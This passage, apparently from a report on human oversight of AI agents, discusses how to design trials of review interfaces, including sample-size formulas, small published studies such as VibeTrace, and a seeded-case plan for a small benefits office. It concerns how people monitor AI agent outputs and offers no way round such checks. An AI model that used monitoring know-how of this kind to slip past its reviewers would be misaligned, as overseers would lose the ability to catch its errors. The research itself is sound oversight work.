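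*Self-Regression-Test* (2026) followed much of this pattern. Its 18 participants judged whether an update to an AI agent had preserved the agent's earlier behaviour. Each made 60 judgements, divided among three displays in a balanced order, and no one saw an item twice. The correct answers came from a separate audit that ran the agents. The gap between participants' confidence and their accuracy shrank from 19 percentage points to 8 with the best-supported display.

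Every such trial should measure time per record and reviewers' confidence, since a display can raise confidence most among people who are wrong. If the new interface raised recognition to 88% but took six minutes a record instead of five, the team would read about 1,417 flagged records a week instead of 1,700. If the team skipped the 283 lowest-ranked flags, and one in 22 of those decisions is wrong, the records it read would contain about 127 errors instead of 140. It would find 112 of them, the same number as with the old interface.

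The number of people depends on how many wrong records each of them judges. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 88%, at the usual 5% level of significance, the trial needs this many judgements of wrong records with each interface:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ (0.88 − 0.80)² ≈ 326

If each person judges ten wrong records with each interface, that comes to 33 people. But a new screen rarely helps everyone equally. If its effect varies from person to person with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the number rises:

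(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2656 ÷ 10 + 0.10²) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 45

The figure 0.2656 is the sum in the middle bracket of the first formula. Published trials have been much smaller:

| Trial | People | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | 14 or 15 questions per interface |
| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* | 12 | 4 results per interface, half of them wrong |
| *Self-Regression-Test* | 18 | 60 updates across three displays, balanced between right and wrong |
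| Needed to detect a rise from 80% to 88% | 45 | 100 records per interface, 10 of them wrong |

The trial with 12 people produced 24 judgements of wrong results for each interface. A trial of that size has only about a 12% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 88%. Detecting even a rise from 80% to 100% would take about 31 judgements. So failing to find an improvement in such a trial is almost no evidence that the interface doesn't work.

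Small trials can still detect large effects. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested VibeTrace, a display for the traces of coding agents, with 20 people. They answered 95% of questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with an ordinary log. However, each trace came with a multiple-choice question that told people what to look for, whereas reviewers of a decision log have to notice problems on their own.

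The participants should also be people who do the job. The VibeTrace participants had experience with coding agents and were 24 years old on average, and those in *Self-Regression-Test* were graduate students. An experienced benefits reviewer knows which mistakes are common and may gain less from a checklist, or may be slower to give up a familiar screen.

Keeping errors at a realistic rate takes more reviewer time than any other requirement. If ten in every 100 records are wrong, a reviewer comparing two interfaces has to read 200 records to see ten wrong ones with each. At five minutes per record, that takes almost 17 hours per reviewer, or 750 hours for 45 reviewers. Making half the records wrong would cut the total to 150 hours, but the trial would then measure how people review when they expect half the records to be wrong. That may be good enough to reject a bad design early, but not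 to choose the final one.

An office with four reviewers can't run the full trial, but it can use its weekly seeds instead. At 40 seeds a week, it would collect the 652 judgements it needs in a little over 16 weeks. Each seeded case can go to all four reviewers, two with each interface, so the office needs only 163 different cases. Reviewers should switch interfaces every day or two, so that a change in the benefit rules affects both interfaces equally. The result would apply to those four people and might not hold for a larger team. The office should write down beforehand that it will adopt the new screen only if reviewers find more errors per hour without marking more sound decisions as wrong, because after four months it will be tempting to adopt the screen just because everyone likes it.
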